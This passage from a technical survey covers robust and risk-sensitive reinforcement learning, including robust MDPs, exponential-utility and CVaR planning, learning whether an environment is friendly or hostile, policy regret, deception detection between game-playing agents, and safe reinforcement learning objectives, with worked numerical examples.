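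In a second experiment, which lasted 300 steps, the agent updated its beliefs whenever it entered a chance tile. Agents with a low α explored more, but they continued to act partly at random, which could lower their reward in the long run. A high β also encouraged exploration, and its effect disappears once the agent has enough data. At the start, however, strong optimism could keep the agent on a bad route.

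All the values of β in that experiment were positive. A pessimistic agent that avoids chance tiles collects no data about them, so it may never become less cautious. In the fully robust limit, data would not help either, because the agents' beliefs never completely rule out any set of push probabilities. The worst model is therefore always the one in which the tile pushes the agent to the worst neighbouring square.

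### Robust Markov decision processes

Another approach uses no beliefs. In a *robust MDP*, the agent has a set of possible transition functions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over this set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains when this problem is easy to solve. The key condition is *rectangularity*, meaning that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in the others. The set of transition functions is then a product of one smaller set per state, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

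With a rectangular set, the adversary can do its worst in every state at once, and the agent can solve the *robust Bellman equation*:

v(s) = max over π, min over P, of Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)], summed over a and s′.

Rosas and colleagues credit this kind of equation to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which an action is a choice of transition probabilities and the reward is the agent's loss. Value iteration therefore still works, but each round includes a minimisation in every state. Grand-Clément notes that this minimisation is efficient for some common sets of transition probabilities, including those based on KL divergence.

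One of Grand-Clément's examples is another form of the two-box game. In the starting state, action one leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad state. Action two leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. An adversary can set p anywhere from 0 to 1, but an agent that chooses its action by tossing a coin still reaches the good state half the time. The set of possible transition probabilities is rectangular across states, but the two actions share the same p. If the adversary could also choose separately for each action, it would make both lead to the bad state, and the agent would have no reason to randomise. Grand-Clément relates the first kind of set to games with simultaneous moves and the second to games where players take turns.

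If the set is rectangular, closed and convex, the agent has an optimal policy that is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the current state. That policy is also optimal in an ordinary MDP with the worst-case probabilities. However, a policy that is optimal in that MDP may not be optimal for the whole set. In the example, every policy does equally well in the worst case, p = 0.5, but only the coin toss gives the guarantee.

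Learning can stop being useful if the set is convex, meaning that it also contains every mixture of its members. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. An agent with memory can try an action once, see where it leads, and reach the good state every time after that, while no stationary policy can guarantee reaching it more than half the time. Once the set also includes p = 0.5, as convexity requires, the agent may have nothing to learn, and memory no longer improves its worst case.

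### One unknown bias or a new one at each toss

Rectangularity can make the worst case much too pessimistic. Suppose an agent wins 1 if two tosses of a coin give different results. The chance of heads, b, is unknown but lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If b is the same for both tosses, the agent's chance of winning is 2b(1 − b), which is at least 0.48. A rectangular set treats "after heads" and "after tails" as separate states, so the adversary can choose b again after the first toss. It can then make the result the agent needs as unlikely as possible, which lowers the agent's chance of winning to 0.4.

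The relative gap widens as the number of tosses grows. If the prize requires ten tosses to alternate perfectly, the worst-case probability of winning is 0.00159 when the bias is fixed and 0.00026 when it can change at every toss, about a sixth as large.

For an ordinary bent coin, 0.48 is the better guarantee, but 0.40 is correct for an opponent that can adapt after the first toss. Grand-Clément warns that problems without rectangularity are generally hard to optimise, because the agent can no longer rely on a separate value for each state. A designer may therefore accept some unnecessary caution to get a problem that a computer can solve.

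Grau-Moya and colleagues' planner also acts as if the model were drawn anew at each step, which can make it too optimistic. Suppose it assigns equal probability to b = 0.4 and b = 0.6. Under either model, the two tosses differ with probability 0.48. At β = 0, the planner averages the models separately for each toss and calculates this probability as 0.5.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

A way of choosing is *time-consistent* if the agent still wants to follow its plan when it reaches a later decision. In the two-toss bet, suppose the agent can sell its ticket for 0.45 only after the first toss. With a single unknown bias, keeping the ticket has an expected payoff of at least 0.48 at the start, so the agent plans to keep it. But after heads the bias might be 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of tails, and after tails it might be 0.4, which leaves a 40% chance of heads. The agent therefore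 sells after either result, much as the maximin agent switched its bet on Ellsberg's urn.

With a rectangular set, keeping the ticket is worth 0.40 from the start, so the agent plans to sell and then does. Its choices are consistent, but it gives up the better guarantee. The infra-Bayesian offsets described earlier keep that guarantee by carrying forward the payoffs from outcomes that did not occur.

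Rosas and colleagues describe two conditions a valuation must meet for backward planning to work. First, valuing the later gambles and then the gamble over those values must give the same result as valuing the whole gamble at once. Second, adding a known reward must change the value in a predictable way. The average and the exponential certainty equivalent meet both conditions, while CVaR meets the second but generally not the first.

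### Risk aversion that fades

Discounting creates a problem even for the exponential certainty equivalent. An agent that applies it directly to its total discounted reward maximises

(1/β) log E[exp(β Σ γ^t r_t)], where r_t is the reward at step t.

By step t, every remaining reward has a factor of γ^t, which affects the agent's choices in the same way as reducing its inverse temperature from β to βγ^t.

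Suppose that at every step the agent chooses between a sure 0.35 and a fair coin that pays 1 or nothing, with β = −2 and γ = 0.9. At first it prefers the sure payoff, because the coin is worth only 0.283. After five steps its inverse temperature is −1.18 and the coin is worth more than 0.35, so the agent gambles from then on. The best policy therefore depends on the time as well as the state.

Porteus proposed an alternative in 1975. His recursion keeps β constant:

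V(s) = max over a of {r(s, a) + (γ/β) log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(βV(s′))}.

In this *recursive* form, the coin is worth 0.283 at every step, and the agent never gambles. The two forms value the possible plans as follows:

| Plan | Direct value | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the sure 0.35 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Always the coin | 3.79 | 2.83 |
| Sure payoff five times, then the coin | 3.94 | 3.11 |

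"Always the coin" ranks above "always the sure payoff" under the direct form and below it under the recursive form. The recursive form is therefore a different objective, not just a more convenient way to calculate the direct value.

The direct plan is time-consistent as long as the agent keeps counting steps from the original start. If it restarts the count at every step, it always takes the first of its five cautious steps and never reaches the gambling stage. A policy that eventually stops changing over time, as the direct plan does after five steps, is called *ultimately stationary*. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) studies such policies.

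The direct form suits an agent that cares about the certainty equivalent of its total. The recursive form is safer for a system that runs for a long time and must stay careful. In the example, the direct agent's inverse temperature is only −0.01 after 50 steps, which makes it almost neutral towards risk.

### Learning the recursive form

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn values from experience. *Q-learning*, a standard method, stores a value for each state and action and adjusts it slightly after each observed transition. Porteus's recursion complicates this because it takes the logarithm of an average. One transition gives an unbiased estimate of the average, but not of its logarithm.

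Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, offer two solutions. The first algorithm keeps a running estimate of the average and updates it faster than the values. The second stores the exponentials of the values, so that the average comes last and a single transition is enough. They prove that both algorithms converge to the recursive solution with probability one.

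Their example shows how much the recursion can change a decision. In one state, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky action gives 1, but the risky action has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises its average values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, so it takes the risky action. An agent using the recursive form at β = −0.1 values them at −47.59 and 0, so it takes the safe one. An agent using the direct form at the same β would eventually start taking the risky action, because its risk aversion fades towards zero.

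*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) showed how fast the two algorithms learn. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of updates. The result covers learning from a single run of experience under a fixed policy, if the run keeps visiting every state and action.

Another test of the algorithms used a grid with a cliff. The penalty was 1 for each step and 30 for a fall. The shortest route ran along the edge, where the agent slipped 2% of the time, while the top row was completely safe. Ordinary Q-learning favoured the edge. With β = −10, both risk-sensitive algorithms favoured routes further from the cliff. The algorithm that stores exponentials gave more similar policies across ten training runs.

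These guarantees apply to the recursive form. Thoppe and colleagues' paper includes a theorem that the recursive form's value equals the direct exponential utility, but the coin example above shows that the two can differ. Naskar and colleagues, who include three of the earlier paper's four authors, also state that the two criteria can rank stationary policies differently.

A reported bound on the difference applies to tasks that always end and never give negative rewards. In these tasks, the best stationary policy's values under the two criteria differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K is the largest expected number of steps to the end. The values are on the exponential scale and all lie between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no information when K(1 − γ) is 1 or more. At γ = 0.9, this happens if K is 10 or more, and the learned policy may then be a poor substitute for the best direct one.

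Two other papers study the recursive form with different sources of data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a simulator that the learner can query in any state. It relies on the fact that the recursive form always has a stationary, pure optimal policy. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) considers learning from a fixed set of past data.

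Without discounting, risk aversion does not fade, and the two forms no longer conflict. In the average-cost problem of Mirza and colleagues, the agent applies the exponential criterion directly to its total cost and still has a stationary, pure optimal policy.

### CVaR over a whole sequence

In a single gamble, CVaR corresponds to an adversary that can multiply each probability by at most k. In 2015, Chow and colleagues extended this robust interpretation to many steps, where the product of the adversary's factors along any path can be at most k.

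In the game with two coins, suppose the agent cares about the worst half of outcomes, so k = 2. It plans to play and, if the first coin lands tails, to toss the second. The adversary can make the first coin certain to land tails, which uses up its cap and leaves the second coin fair. Or it can leave the first coin fair and make the agent certain to lose on the second. In both cases the agent loses half the time, so the plan is worth 0.5. If the adversary had a new cap of 2 at each toss, it could make the agent lose every time.

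The agent prefers this plan to the sure 0.4. After tails, however, it will abandon the plan if it considers only the worst half of the outcomes still possible. By that standard the second coin is worth 0, so the agent takes the sure 0.2. An agent that foresees this change of mind values playing at 0.2, so it takes the sure 0.4 at the start.

The agent can keep to the original plan by remembering how much of the cap the adversary has left. Chow and colleagues proposed adding this quantity to the state and working backwards as usual, and many later papers used this method. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method gives the right value for a fixed policy but can fail when the agent uses it to choose a policy.

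Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states. In the first, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. In the second, it always gets 10. The objective is again the average of the worst half of outcomes. With the sure 0, that average is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of all the cases that pay −50 and some that pay 10, and averages −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the method returns 4.

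The error arises because the method finds the agent's best action for each way the adversary could divide its cap, and only then lets the adversary choose a division. A real agent has to commit to its policy first. To hold the agent to 0, the adversary must use the whole cap to make the first state certain. Under the equation, the agent can then switch to the gamble, which averages 40 when the adversary has nothing left. To prevent this, the adversary chooses a division that leaves the agent with 4. A finer grid of caps does not remove the error.

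This mistake is dangerous for a cautious agent because the calculated value is higher than any policy can deliver. At the division the method selects, the sure payoff and the gamble also look equally good, although their true values are 0 and −14. Hau and colleagues point out that researchers had already applied the method to motion planning for automated vehicles.

*Entropic value at risk* is the worst-case average under a KL budget. Hau and colleagues found that an earlier backward method for it could give the wrong value even for a fixed policy. They corrected the method for fixed policies, but choosing a policy remains a problem. *Value at risk* is the highest payoff for which the agent's chance of falling short is no more than a stated level. A backward method does work for this measure, because its formula does not minimise over distributions.

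For CVaR, an agent can instead add the reward it has collected so far to the state. Hau and colleagues' objection does not apply to this method, but the method can turn a small problem into one with a continuous range of states, so researchers have considered it inefficient in practice.

Remembering the adversary's remaining cap also does not give the agent a single policy that suits every level of caution. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which three agents start by caring about the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of outcomes, respectively. They reach the same state with the same remaining risk level, but each needs to take a different action. A designer who wants to change the level of caution may therefore have to solve the problem again.

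## Learning whether the environment is friendly or hostile

All of these planners need the designer to supply β or an uncertainty set, but the designer rarely knows in advance whether the environment is friendly or hostile. Mistaking a friendly environment for a hostile one, or the reverse, lowers the win rate, so an agent with many rounds left has good reason to find out which it faces. It can estimate β from experience, but only if it sometimes acts in a way that a hostile environment could exploit.

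### Estimating β from outcomes

The reactive model gives the probability of each move by the environment for a given β, prior strategy and agent's policy. The same formula shows how strongly an observed move supports each value of β. For the bandit with prior (0.4, 0.6), if the agent pulls arm one with probability p,

log odds that arm one holds the reward = log(0.4 / 0.6) + β(2p − 1).

Exactly one arm holds the reward, so the agent always finds out where it was. Suppose the agent considers β = −1 (hostile), 0 (indifferent) and 1 (friendly) equally likely, pulls arm two with certainty and wins nothing. The reward was then in arm one. The probability of this is 0.644 if the bandit is hostile, 0.4 if it is indifferent and 0.197 if it is friendly. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probabilities for hostile, indifferent and friendly move from one third each to 52%, 32% and 16%.

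Ortega and Legg suggest combining this update with *Thompson sampling*, a standard way to act while still learning:

1. Draw a value of β at random, according to the current probabilities. If the environment's prior strategy is also unknown, draw that too.
2. Play the policy that would be best if the drawn values were true.
3. Observe the environment's move and update the probabilities, taking into account the policy just played.
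4. Repeat from the first step.

An agent that is unsure about β thus tries policies for both friendly and hostile environments, each with a frequency that roughly matches the probability it assigns to the corresponding value of β. As evidence accumulates, it settles on one policy. The designer still has to decide whether the environment can observe the policy drawn for the current round. If it can, the formula should use that policy. If the environment can observe only how the agent draws policies, it reacts to the average over all possible draws, and using the drawn policy would bias the estimate.

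Ortega and colleagues had already used this method in 2015 for their reactive bandits with normally distributed payoffs. They reported that its performance differed qualitatively from that of well-known bandit algorithms, including UCB1, which adds a bonus for rarely tried arms to each arm's average payoff so far and pulls the arm with the highest total. According to their poster, UCB1's pull frequencies did not converge to the optimum, while the Thompson sampler learned the true parameter very quickly and its mixed strategy converged to the optimal one.

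The two-armed bandit shows how UCB1 can fail by being predictable. Except when there is a tie, UCB1's past observations fully determine its next pull, so it plays a pure strategy that a bandit with access to the algorithm and those observations can predict. At β = −1, UCB1 has a calculated win rate of 19.7% on arm one and 35.6% on arm two. It settles on arm two, although choosing arms by coin toss would have won half the time.

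The 2015 comparison favours the Thompson sampler because the bandits behaved exactly as its model assumed. The results show that an agent can learn β when its model is right, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so when the environment reacts in some other way.

### Safe policies can be uninformative

At p = 0.5 the term with β disappears from the formula for the log odds. Tossing a coin is the agent's best protection against a strong foe, but an agent that does so sees the same outcomes, on average, from a friend, a foe and an indifferent bandit. It therefore learns nothing about β however long it plays, and cannot discover that there is no foe.

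The table gives calculated values for an agent that starts with even odds on β = −1 and β = 0 when the bandit is hostile. The evidence is the average amount, in nats, by which each round shifts the log odds towards the truth. The last column gives the number of rounds needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 at that average rate.

| Probability of arm one | Reward at β = −1 | Reward at β = 0 | Evidence per round | Rounds to 20 to 1 |
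|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.400 | 0.095 | 32 |
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.600 | 0.121 | 25 |
| 0.297 | 0.500 | 0.541 | 0.020 | 147 |
| 0.40 | 0.510 | 0.520 | 0.005 | 610 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | never |

Always pulling arm two yields more reward and more information than always pulling arm one, which makes the latter a poor experiment. Over 25 rounds, an agent that always pulls arm two wins about 3.6 fewer rewards than one that tosses a coin if the bandit is hostile, and 2.5 more if it is indifferent. Tossing a coin is the only policy in the table that provides no evidence about the bandit. The equilibrium policy, with p = 0.297, wins as often as the coin toss against the hostile bandit and still provides some evidence. Safety and learning therefore conflict in this bandit, but only mildly.

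The evidence per round equals the KL divergence between the bandit's behaviour and its prior, which is also the quantity that limits the foe in the reactive model. If the agent knows the foe's prior, the foe therefore cannot lower the agent's reward without leaving evidence. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the foe lowers the average by h per round, Pinsker's inequality implies at least 2h² nats of evidence per round. An agent that compares the right two hypotheses then needs at most about 1.5/h² rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1, and loses at most about 1.5/h in reward before then. For h = 0.244, the loss from always pulling arm two, these limits are about 25 rounds and 6 units of reward. For h = 0.01, they are about 15,000 rounds and 150 units, so a weak foe can do more total damage than a strong one before the agent notices.

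The conflict is sharper when the boxes are equally likely to start with. A fully rational agent's best policy against any foe, weak or strong, is then to flip a fair coin, and it learns nothing from doing so. If it wrongly concludes that it faces a foe, it will never correct the mistake by playing its best policy. A Thompson sampler can correct the mistake as long as it gives some probability to a friend. If that probability is 5%, it sticks to one box in about one round in 20, and it learns from those rounds.

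Whether such a test is worth running depends on how long the agent will play. Suppose it faces either the perfect friend or the perfect foe from the two-box game. If it commits to one box for a single round, it wins with the friend and loses to the foe, so one round shows which it faces. With N rounds to play, the test raises the expected total if the probability of a friend is above 1/(N + 1), which is 1% for 99 rounds. This calculation assumes equal stakes in every round. A test that could break the agent or injure someone would need a much better reason.

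### Testing for a reaction without a model

The table assumes that the agent knows the bandit's prior strategy. If the agent doesn't, it cannot infer β from the results of a single policy. An agent that always pulls arm two and wins 35.6% of the time may face a hostile bandit with the prior (0.4, 0.6) or an indifferent one whose prior favours arm one. To tell them apart, the agent has to vary its policy. For two policies with different values of p, β equals the difference in the log odds for arm one divided by twice the difference in p. The coin provides a baseline because it leaves the bandit at its prior.

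Ortega and Legg also propose a test that does not require estimating β. It checks whether the environment's move z still depends on the agent's policy π once the agent's action x is known. The test measures this dependence with the conditional mutual information I(π; z | x), which is zero for an environment that does not react to the policy. If it is above zero, the environment must have some access to the agent's private strategy.

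For example, an agent might choose at random in each round between pulling arm two for certain and tossing a coin to pick an arm, then look only at the rounds in which it pulled arm two. With an indifferent bandit, arm two wins 60% of the time under both policies. At β = −1, it wins 60% of the time when the coin picked it and 35.6% when the agent was certain to pull it. The mutual information works out to about 0.020 nats per round. At β = 1, arm two wins 60% of the time when the coin picked it and 80.3% when the agent was certain to pull it.

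A positive result shows that the environment reacts, but not whether it is friendly or hostile. To tell which, the agent has to check whether being predictable raised or lowered its payoff. Small positive values can also occur by chance. With two policies and two outcomes, the estimate from n observations averages about 1/(2n) if the environment does not react, or 0.005 when n is 100.

The test result also depends on how often the agent changes its policy. If the agent keeps each policy for many rounds, the environment may be reacting to its recent actions, which are public, and the test will then wrongly suggest spying. Choosing a new policy at random every round avoids this error, but it may hide the hostility of a foe that learns slowly from past behaviour, because the foe has nothing stable to learn. An agent that wants to detect both spying and learning from past behaviour needs to try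 both schedules.

### Doing well without knowing the attitude

An agent may not need to learn whether its environment is friendly or hostile if one algorithm performs well in every case. Research on bandits has traditionally distinguished *stochastic* bandits, where each arm's payoffs follow a fixed probability distribution, from *adversarial* bandits, where the payoffs can change arbitrarily from round to round. The usual measure of performance is *external regret*, the difference between what the best single arm would have earned over the same sequence of payoffs and what the agent earned.

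Specialised algorithms achieve regret of order log T over T rounds in the stochastic case and √T in the adversarial case. Ignoring constants, these are about 14 and 1,000 after a million rounds. Bubeck and Slivkins showed in 2012 that a single algorithm can come close to both. It first assumes fixed odds, then switches permanently to an adversarial method if the results look inconsistent with them. Auer and Chiang improved the stochastic rate to log T in 2016. Zimmert and Seldin later achieved the best possible order in both cases with one regularised update rule, which doesn't require the kind of bandit or the number of rounds as input. In 2020, Jin and Luo extended the approach to MDPs with known transition probabilities.

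These guarantees help even against the reactive foe. One of the two boxes must hold the reward in at least half of the rounds, so an agent whose average regret shrinks to zero wins at least half the time in the long run. The agent gets this maximin guarantee without assuming hostility. If the odds are fixed at 70:30, it wins close to 70% of the time. With a friend, however, the guarantee is still only one half. Ortega and Legg note that such algorithms leave out the friendly case and do not distinguish between degrees of attitude.

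Some environments are only partly adversarial. *Bandits with adversarial scaling* (2020) considers an adversary that can multiply all the rewards in a round by the same factor, so it cannot change which arm is better. It can still mislead an agent that compares averages from different rounds. If the arms pay 0.7 and 0.3, and the adversary multiplies rewards by 0.2 whenever it foresees that the agent will pull the better arm, the agent sees an average of 0.14 from the better arm and 0.30 from the other. The paper shows that two adaptive algorithms are robust to this adversary, and gives two natural attacks that defeat other algorithms designed for fixed odds.

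*Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) points out that Thompson sampling can work for arbitrary payoffs, even though the agent has no correct likelihood to use. Gravin and colleagues found in 2016 that the learner's exact equilibrium strategy in a discounted problem with three options is a form of Thompson sampling. The 2025 paper therefore studies learners whose prior comes from a strong adversary's strategy, in problems where the learner sees every option's reward after each round. The prior is used to get a worst-case guarantee, and the learner need not believe that it describes the actual opponent.

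### Regret when the environment reacts

External regret is calculated as if the environment would have offered the same payoffs had the agent acted differently. This is false when the environment reacts to the agent's policy. *Policy regret* instead compares the agent's reward with what another policy would have earned once the environment had reacted to it. Ortega and colleagues used an averaged form, policy pseudo-regret, to compare algorithms on their reactive bandits.

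The two measures can disagree badly. The table gives calculated values per round for the bandit with prior (0.4, 0.6), where policy regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy, mixed or pure:

| Bandit | Agent's policy | Reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = −1 | Always arm two | 0.356 | 0.289 | 0.155 |
| β = −1 | Fair coin | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| β = 1 | Always arm one | 0.644 | 0 | 0.159 |
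| β = 1 | Fair coin | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.303 |

If an agent always pulls arm two against the hostile bandit, its external regret suggests that it should have pulled arm one, but the bandit would then have moved the reward. If an agent always pulls arm one with the friendly bandit, it has no external regret, because arm one held the reward more often. It therefore gets no indication that the friendly bandit would have helped it more on arm two.

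The same problem arises when the environment is neither friendly nor hostile. Suppose an employer can give tasks to an experienced worker who succeeds half the time, or to a novice who fails at first but always succeeds after 100 tasks. An algorithm that judges the novice by the first few results will stay with the experienced worker. It will have low external regret, even though it never learns that the novice would have done better with practice.

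No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every reactive environment. For example, the first box the agent opens might determine whether it ever wins again, and the agent cannot know beforehand which box to avoid. Whichever it opens, it risks losing everything the other choice would have earned. Policy regret is a reasonable target only if the effects of each action eventually fade. If the environment reacts only to the last ten rounds, for instance, the agent can keep each policy for 100 rounds, ignore the first ten results and compare the rest. This takes longer than judging each round separately, and it gives a hostile environment more time to exploit each predictable policy.

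### Friend-or-foe learning

A simpler approach is to tell the agent which attitude to expect. Michael Littman's *Friend-or-Foe Q-learning* (2001) does this for games with several players and many steps. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, it stores a value for each combination of the players' actions. If the designer labels the other player a friend, the agent assumes both will choose the combination that is best for the agent. If the label is foe, the agent uses the maximin value, and may randomise its actions to get it.

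With the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier, an agent using the friend rule hunts the stag, and one using the foe rule takes the hare. If the friend label is wrong, the agent can end up hunting alone and getting −10, and the update does not correct the label. *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2022) describes an agent that uses the opponent's past behaviour to update its belief about the opponent's type. The agent stores this belief in the parameters of its value network.

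In 2017, Leike and colleagues tested whether two general-purpose learning algorithms could cope with friendly, hostile and random environments without being told which one they were in. Their test, the original version of the two-box game, had one room where a friend placed the reward, one where a foe placed it, and one where it was placed at random. The friend and foe predicted the agent's next choice from its past ones, giving recent choices more weight. The researchers trained each algorithm separately in each room, for a million steps and with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

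The algorithm A2C, which can learn a mixed policy, came close to the best stationary policy in all three rooms. Rainbow, which learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value, did well with the friend and, for most seeds, in the random room. Like many algorithms of this type, it explored by taking a random action with a probability that fell from 100% to 1% during training. Against the foe, it learned to exploit this exploration by walking into a wall until a random action took it left or right, so in effect it chose a box by chance.

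This worked until the random actions became rare. The agent depended on them to be unpredictable, but its designers had planned to remove them. When only 1% of actions were random, and if all four moves were equally likely, a random step left or right would come once in 200 steps on average, but an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

The test was a useful early demonstration, but it had two limits. Each agent trained in only one room, so the experiment measured whether an algorithm could adapt to a room's attitude, not whether an agent could recognise that attitude and switch its behaviour to match. The best stationary policy is also a weak benchmark against this foe. As described, the foe puts the reward in the box it thinks the agent is less likely to choose, so an agent with a memory could work out the foe's prediction, open that box and win far more than half the time.

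### Attitudes that change

An estimate of β from past rounds helps only if β stays the same. Ortega and Legg acknowledge that their definition covers a single round, and that learning requires extra assumptions such as stationarity.

The longer a two-armed bandit has been friendly, the longer it can exploit an agent after turning hostile before the agent notices. Suppose an agent starts by giving equal probability to β = 1 and β = −1 and always pulls arm two. After 20 rounds with the friendly bandit, the calculated odds that it is friendly are about 4,500 to 1. If the bandit then turns hostile, the agent needs about 18 more rounds to return to even odds. After 200 friendly rounds, it would need about 177.

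An agent detects a change in the environment's attitude sooner if its model allows for one. If the agent assumes a 1% chance per round that the attitude reverses, the probability it assigns to facing a foe never falls much below 1%, and it returns to 50% after about ten hostile rounds, however long the friendly period was. However, the agent never fully trusts a real friend. The model also treats changes as random, so it gives no protection against a foe that cooperates until the stakes are high.

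### Opponents that pretend

An opponent can also exploit the agent's inference. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that differ in how deeply they reason about each other. An agent may assume that its opponent does not model others. An opponent that reasons more deeply knows this, and can simulate the agent's beliefs and choose actions that manipulate them.

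The main example is a game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender proposes how to divide one unit of money, in steps of 0.1, and a receiver accepts or rejects. If the receiver rejects, neither gets anything. The receiver believes that the sender is one of three types. One makes random offers, and the other two try to keep as much as they can, with different limits on how much they will give up. Rejecting low offers can get these two to offer more. It has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver should accept any offer from that type.

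A deceptive sender therefore imitates the random one. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then makes much lower offers, which the receiver accepts. Depending on its limit, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

Bayes' rule does not help the receiver, because it only compares the receiver's hypotheses with each other and does not test whether any of them fits the offers. The random type gives the same probability to every sequence of offers, so the receiver can come to doubt it only if another type predicts the sequence better, and the receiver has no such type. Yet the offers as a whole are suspicious, since by calculation a random sender would make ten offers in a row of 0.2 or less only about twice in a million games.

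Alon and colleagues add such a check. The agent simulates what each type in its model would do and tests whether the opponent's behaviour is typical of that type. Depending on the type, it compares either how often each action occurs or how much a file-compression program shrinks the sequence of actions, which measures how repetitive the sequence is. It also tests whether its own total reward is within the range that the type would produce. If a type fails either test, the agent permanently rules it out. When no type is left, the agent stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. This policy is minimax in zero-sum games and *grim trigger*, which refuses to cooperate for the rest of the game, in games where both sides can gain.

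The check improved the receiver's share even though the deceiver knew exactly how it worked. To avoid triggering it, the deceiver had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total within the expected range. The deceiver could still take more than a fair share, but less than before. The threat of ending cooperation only deters an opponent that knows about it, so an opponent that didn't know would keep deceiving the receiver until the receiver stopped cooperating.

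When the check was set strictly, the receiver sometimes decided that a random sender was not random, stopped cooperating and earned less. Designers can tune the check on the types they know, but they cannot measure how often it misses a deceiver that nobody has modelled. The check also assumes that an opponent's type stays fixed during the game.

A Thompson sampler for β has the same weakness as the unprotected receiver. It considers only environments that react to its policy according to one formula with a constant β. If a foe behaves differently, the sampler will still arrive at some value of β, and its posterior may concentrate heavily on that value. Comparing actual rewards with those predicted from the estimated β would reveal at least some of these cases.

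### Caution about the opponent's type

An agent that has not yet identified its opponent can apply a risk measure to its beliefs about the opponent's type. In the earlier two-box example, the agent believes there is a 30% chance of a friend, a 10% chance of a foe and a 60% chance of random placement. Always opening the same box yields 1 with a friend, 0 with a foe and 0.5 with random placement, or 0.6 on average. Over the worst 25% of cases, it yields an average of only 0.3, while choosing a box by coin toss yields 0.5, so an agent that uses CVaR at this level tosses the coin. With these beliefs, the agent would stick to one box only if it averaged over at least the worst 80% of cases.

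*Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) applies conditional value at risk (CVaR) to games with many steps. Each player has a type that determines its rewards and behaviour, and the risk measure covers all combinations of types. The paper adapts three training methods. In the first, the players take turns improving against each other; in the second, a player improves against a running average of the other's past policies; and in the third, both improve at the same time.

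Eriksson and colleagues tested the methods on 100 randomly generated games. When the goal was the players' joint welfare, simultaneous training gave an average utility of 6.01 with the ordinary objective but −4.21 with the risk-sensitive one. They report large gains on the risk-adjusted measure, but several of those values are higher than the corresponding averages. This should be impossible, because they define the measure as the average of the worst outcomes, which cannot exceed the average of all outcomes. The size of the benefit therefore remains unclear.

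This kind of caution should decrease as the agent learns. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, Tao and Xu (2026) analyse players who meet repeatedly and start with different beliefs about how common each type is. For instance, a firm setting its price may not know its rivals' costs (their types) or how those costs are distributed. They apply one risk measure to the rival's type and another to the unknown distribution. They also study a simpler version that merges the two uncertainties under a single risk measure.

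They prove that, under suitable conditions, the equilibria of both versions approach the one that players would reach if they knew the true distribution, and give bounds on how fast this happens. Players become less uncertain about the distribution with experience, but the next rival could still be a bad one, so a risk-averse player continues to guard against that risk.

The proof assumes that every player's type becomes public after each round and that the players' actions do not influence later types. A hostile environment may not meet these conditions. When both hold, a cautious player sees the same data as a bold one, so Tao and Xu can separate learning from caution. An agent that must infer a hidden attitude from its own wins and losses lacks this advantage, because its policy determines how much it learns.

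## How robust and risk-sensitive policies relate to safe reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from wins and losses whether its environment is friendly or hostile must survive the losses to use what it has learned. A helicopter that crashes while learning to hover, for example, cannot do so. *Safe reinforcement learning* deals with tasks of this kind. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where the agent must also perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints, during learning, after deployment or both.

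Their survey divides the methods into two groups. Some change the objective, so that the agent no longer aims only at the highest average return. Others keep the original objective and change how the agent explores, either by giving it outside knowledge or by using a measure of risk to choose which actions to try. The groups overlap, since an agent with a different objective also tries different actions. Robust and risk-sensitive policies belong to the first group. Changing the objective alone does little to protect an agent that has not yet learned what is dangerous.

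### One choice under different objectives

García and Fernández sort most of the changed objectives into worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained criteria. Three policies show how these can disagree:

- Policy A pays 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 otherwise.
- Policy B always pays 8.
- Policy C pays 9 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise.

| Objective | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
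| Average payoff | 8.9 | 8 | 8.5 | A |
| Worst outcome | −100 | 8 | 4 | B |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −1 | 8 | 4 | B |
| Certainty equivalent, β = −0.1 | −53.96 | 8 | 8.37 | C |
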